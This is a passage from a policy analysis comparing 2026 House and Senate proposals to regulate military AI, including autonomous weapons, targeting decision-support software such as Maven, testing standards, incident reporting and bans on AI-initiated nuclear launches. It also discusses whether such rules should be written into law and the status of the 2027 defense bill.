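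Kelly's proposal would also give the director 18 months to publish standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for reliability, robustness, security and how well people and machines work together. Outsiders could then compare the Pentagon's idea of "sufficient confidence" with a published standard, even if the results for particular weapons stayed secret.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons too.

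### AI that influences decisions on force

The House text deals most directly with decision-support software such as Maven. It would require the new policies to cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons as well as AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. Its examples are operational planning, target development, recommendations to engage a target, and weaponeering (working out which weapon to use and how).

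Maven does several of these things, so the House approach would almost certainly cover it and any commercial model that helped it do them. Unlike the CSIS proposal to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon, the House approach does not require calling an advisory program a weapon.

The word "intended" leaves a gap. If an officer pasted surveillance reports into a general-purpose chatbot on the Pentagon's internal AI platform and asked which buildings to attack, the answer might influence a strike as much as a recommendation from Maven would, even though nobody intended the chatbot for targeting. The Pentagon could fill this gap by categorizing uses as well as systems, and the House text already refers to "operational use cases".

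The duties would still fall on the Pentagon, so a company would not necessarily have to do anything differently. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, addresses suppliers more directly. It defines a "covered contractor" as an entity that develops or provides a frontier AI model for the department, and the contracts it covers include those for training, fine-tuning and hosting models (U.S. Senate, 2026).

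The House text does not specify how much testing or human review is enough. The policies it requires must include testing "commensurate with mission risk", rules for operator intervention, and procedures for fielding systems quickly after changes to their software, models or data. Three of the eight required elements use the word "appropriate". The Pentagon could comply by creating a category for AI-generated target lists and requiring only a yearly accuracy check. By July, according to Basumallik and colleagues, the House markup also required procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force.

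Section 1512 of the same House package, by contrast, sets a goal of making new AI systems available on the department's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their public release. The systems must still comply with existing testing rules. The section excludes software for a single program, so the goal would not apply to a drone's targeting computer. But if a shared platform also recommended targets, officials would have to reconcile the 30-day goal with whatever tests they adopted under section 1513.

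The Senate committee's bill and Kelly's could both cover a commercial model as an "AI capability". Kelly's bill applies to any AI capability the Pentagon develops, acquires or operates, and does not define the term. Read literally, this includes a payroll chatbot, although a duty to preserve human responsibility over the use of force would require little for such a system. The bill could require supervision, records and training for a model used in Maven, even though the certification would apply only to weapons.

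### Incidents and prohibited uses

Incident reporting is one of the few subjects where the House and Senate drafts clearly overlap. The Senate committee's bill would create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Section 1501 of the House text would set up a program to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development through operation.

The reason near misses matter is clearest in Kelly's version, which covers incidents in which AI selected a target inconsistent with the commander's intent, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". If software marks a school bus as a missile launcher and the operator rejects the target, nobody is hurt, but engineers learn about a flaw that might kill people next time. Kelly wants the repository modeled on aviation safety reporting, with classified briefings to the defense committees twice a year.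 With enough reports, and a count of how often troops used each system, the Pentagon could check its test results against how the systems perform in operations.

The Senate committee's bill would also prohibit AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association notes that the bill does not include Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would also bar the military from using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", and from using it to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

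Autonomous weapons and surveillance are the two subjects on which Anthropic refused to give way in its contract dispute with the Pentagon. The rule on lethal force is much weaker than the company's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, because it would allow an autonomous weapon as long as the human judgment behind its use was "appropriate". The surveillance language is also less specific than that of other Democratic proposals, according to the Arms Control Association.

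| | Senate committee's bill | House section 1513 | Kelly's S. 4682 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and AI intended to influence decisions on force | Autonomous weapons and any AI capability |
| Main duties | Human judgment, review, testing, records, and a ban on AI deciding a nuclear launch | Revise the directive and other policies within a year | Human responsibility, records, training, and certification of weapons that can work unsupervised |
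| Waiver | Not directly addressed | Not addressed, but the policies must cover temporary or conditional use | None |
| Reporting | Incident repository | Progress report after 180 days, a briefing on the finished policies, then reports twice a year through 2032 | Reports twice a year until six years after enactment, and an incident repository |
| Would it cover a commercial model in a targeting system? | Probably, as an AI capability | Yes, if the system is intended for targeting | Yes for the design duties, but certification only as part of a weapon |

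The House reports would have to list each system and use that officials had reviewed, and whether they had approved, restricted or suspended it. That would be a large change for decision-support software, because existing reporting laws concern only the directive and autonomous weapons.

### Should the policy be law?

The main reason to put the policy into law is that a statute would stay in force until Congress changed it. At present the Pentagon can weaken a requirement and explain the change to Congress up to 30 days later. The Barrier Removal Board also could not waive a statute, because it can waive only non-statutory rules.

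A law could also apply the same limits to every supplier's model, so the protections would not depend on which company won a contract or how hard it bargained.

Congress can also set as broad a scope as it likes. It could cover the CIA, which the directive does not, but none of the three proposals would. The Pentagon could extend its own policy to decision-support software such as Maven without a statute. The case for a law covering such software therefore depends less on the Pentagon's authority than on whether it will make that change and whether its next leaders will keep it.

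One argument against putting the policy into law is that it would be harder to update. In 2023 the Pentagon exempted defensive weapons on uncrewed ships from the senior review. If the 2012 rules had been a statute, it would have had to wait for Congress to change them. Basumallik and colleagues warn that detailed rules could prove too rigid or quickly become outdated, and suggest a law that expires after one or two years so that lawmakers have to revisit it.

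Congress passes a defense act every year and can use it to update an outdated rule. But that may be too slow if an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, and an unrelated dispute can delay the bill. A statute without a waiver could also keep a weapon from troops who urgently need it, even if the only missing step is a signature.

Another objection is that Congress should defer to commanders, who know the mission and can weigh the risk of hitting the wrong target against the danger to their own troops. This is a good reason not to set by law how many seconds an operator must think before approving a strike, but a much weaker reason not to require tests before fielding, which take place long before a commander has to weigh those risks. Congress already legislated on testing when it created the operational test office.

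Putting the policy into law would not clarify the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment," which officials would still interpret. Kelly's bill gives injured civilians no right to sue, so enforcement would depend mostly on hearings, budgets and the certifying official. People who want to ban autonomous weapons have a further reason for doubt, because the Senate committee's bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and a legal procedure for approving them could make them harder to ban later.

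These objections apply more to a detailed statute than to a short one. Congress could require realistic tests, a named approving official, incident reports, and waivers that expire, and leave in the directive the definitions and technical criteria that engineers and commanders may need to change. Basumallik and colleagues allow for this approach, suggesting that Congress could write only parts of the directive into law and preserve some power to waive them. An expiry date would suit the technical rules better than the basic duties, because a requirement to test weapons is unlikely to become obsolete in two years.

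### Where the bill stands

None of these proposals is law. The House passed its version of the 2027 act in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In the Senate, a July 14 vote to open debate failed with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026).

Senate Democrats blocked the defense policy bill over the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026), and not over autonomous weapons.

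In mid-October, the Senate still had only its committee's version of the bill, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compared with the House-passed version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to add robust guardrails in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). Congress was still considering what to include on December 3, according to a Washington Sun report on AI chip exports, and no final compromise text appears to be public.

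It is too early to say which provisions will survive. Incident reporting has a good chance because committees in both chambers approved versions of it. Both sides also want new policy on autonomous weapons but disagree about who should write it. A compromise could give the Pentagon the House's one-year deadline and use parts of the Senate text as minimum requirements. If Congress passed that in late December 2026, the revised directive would be due in late December 2027, more than 15 months after the deadline Trump set.
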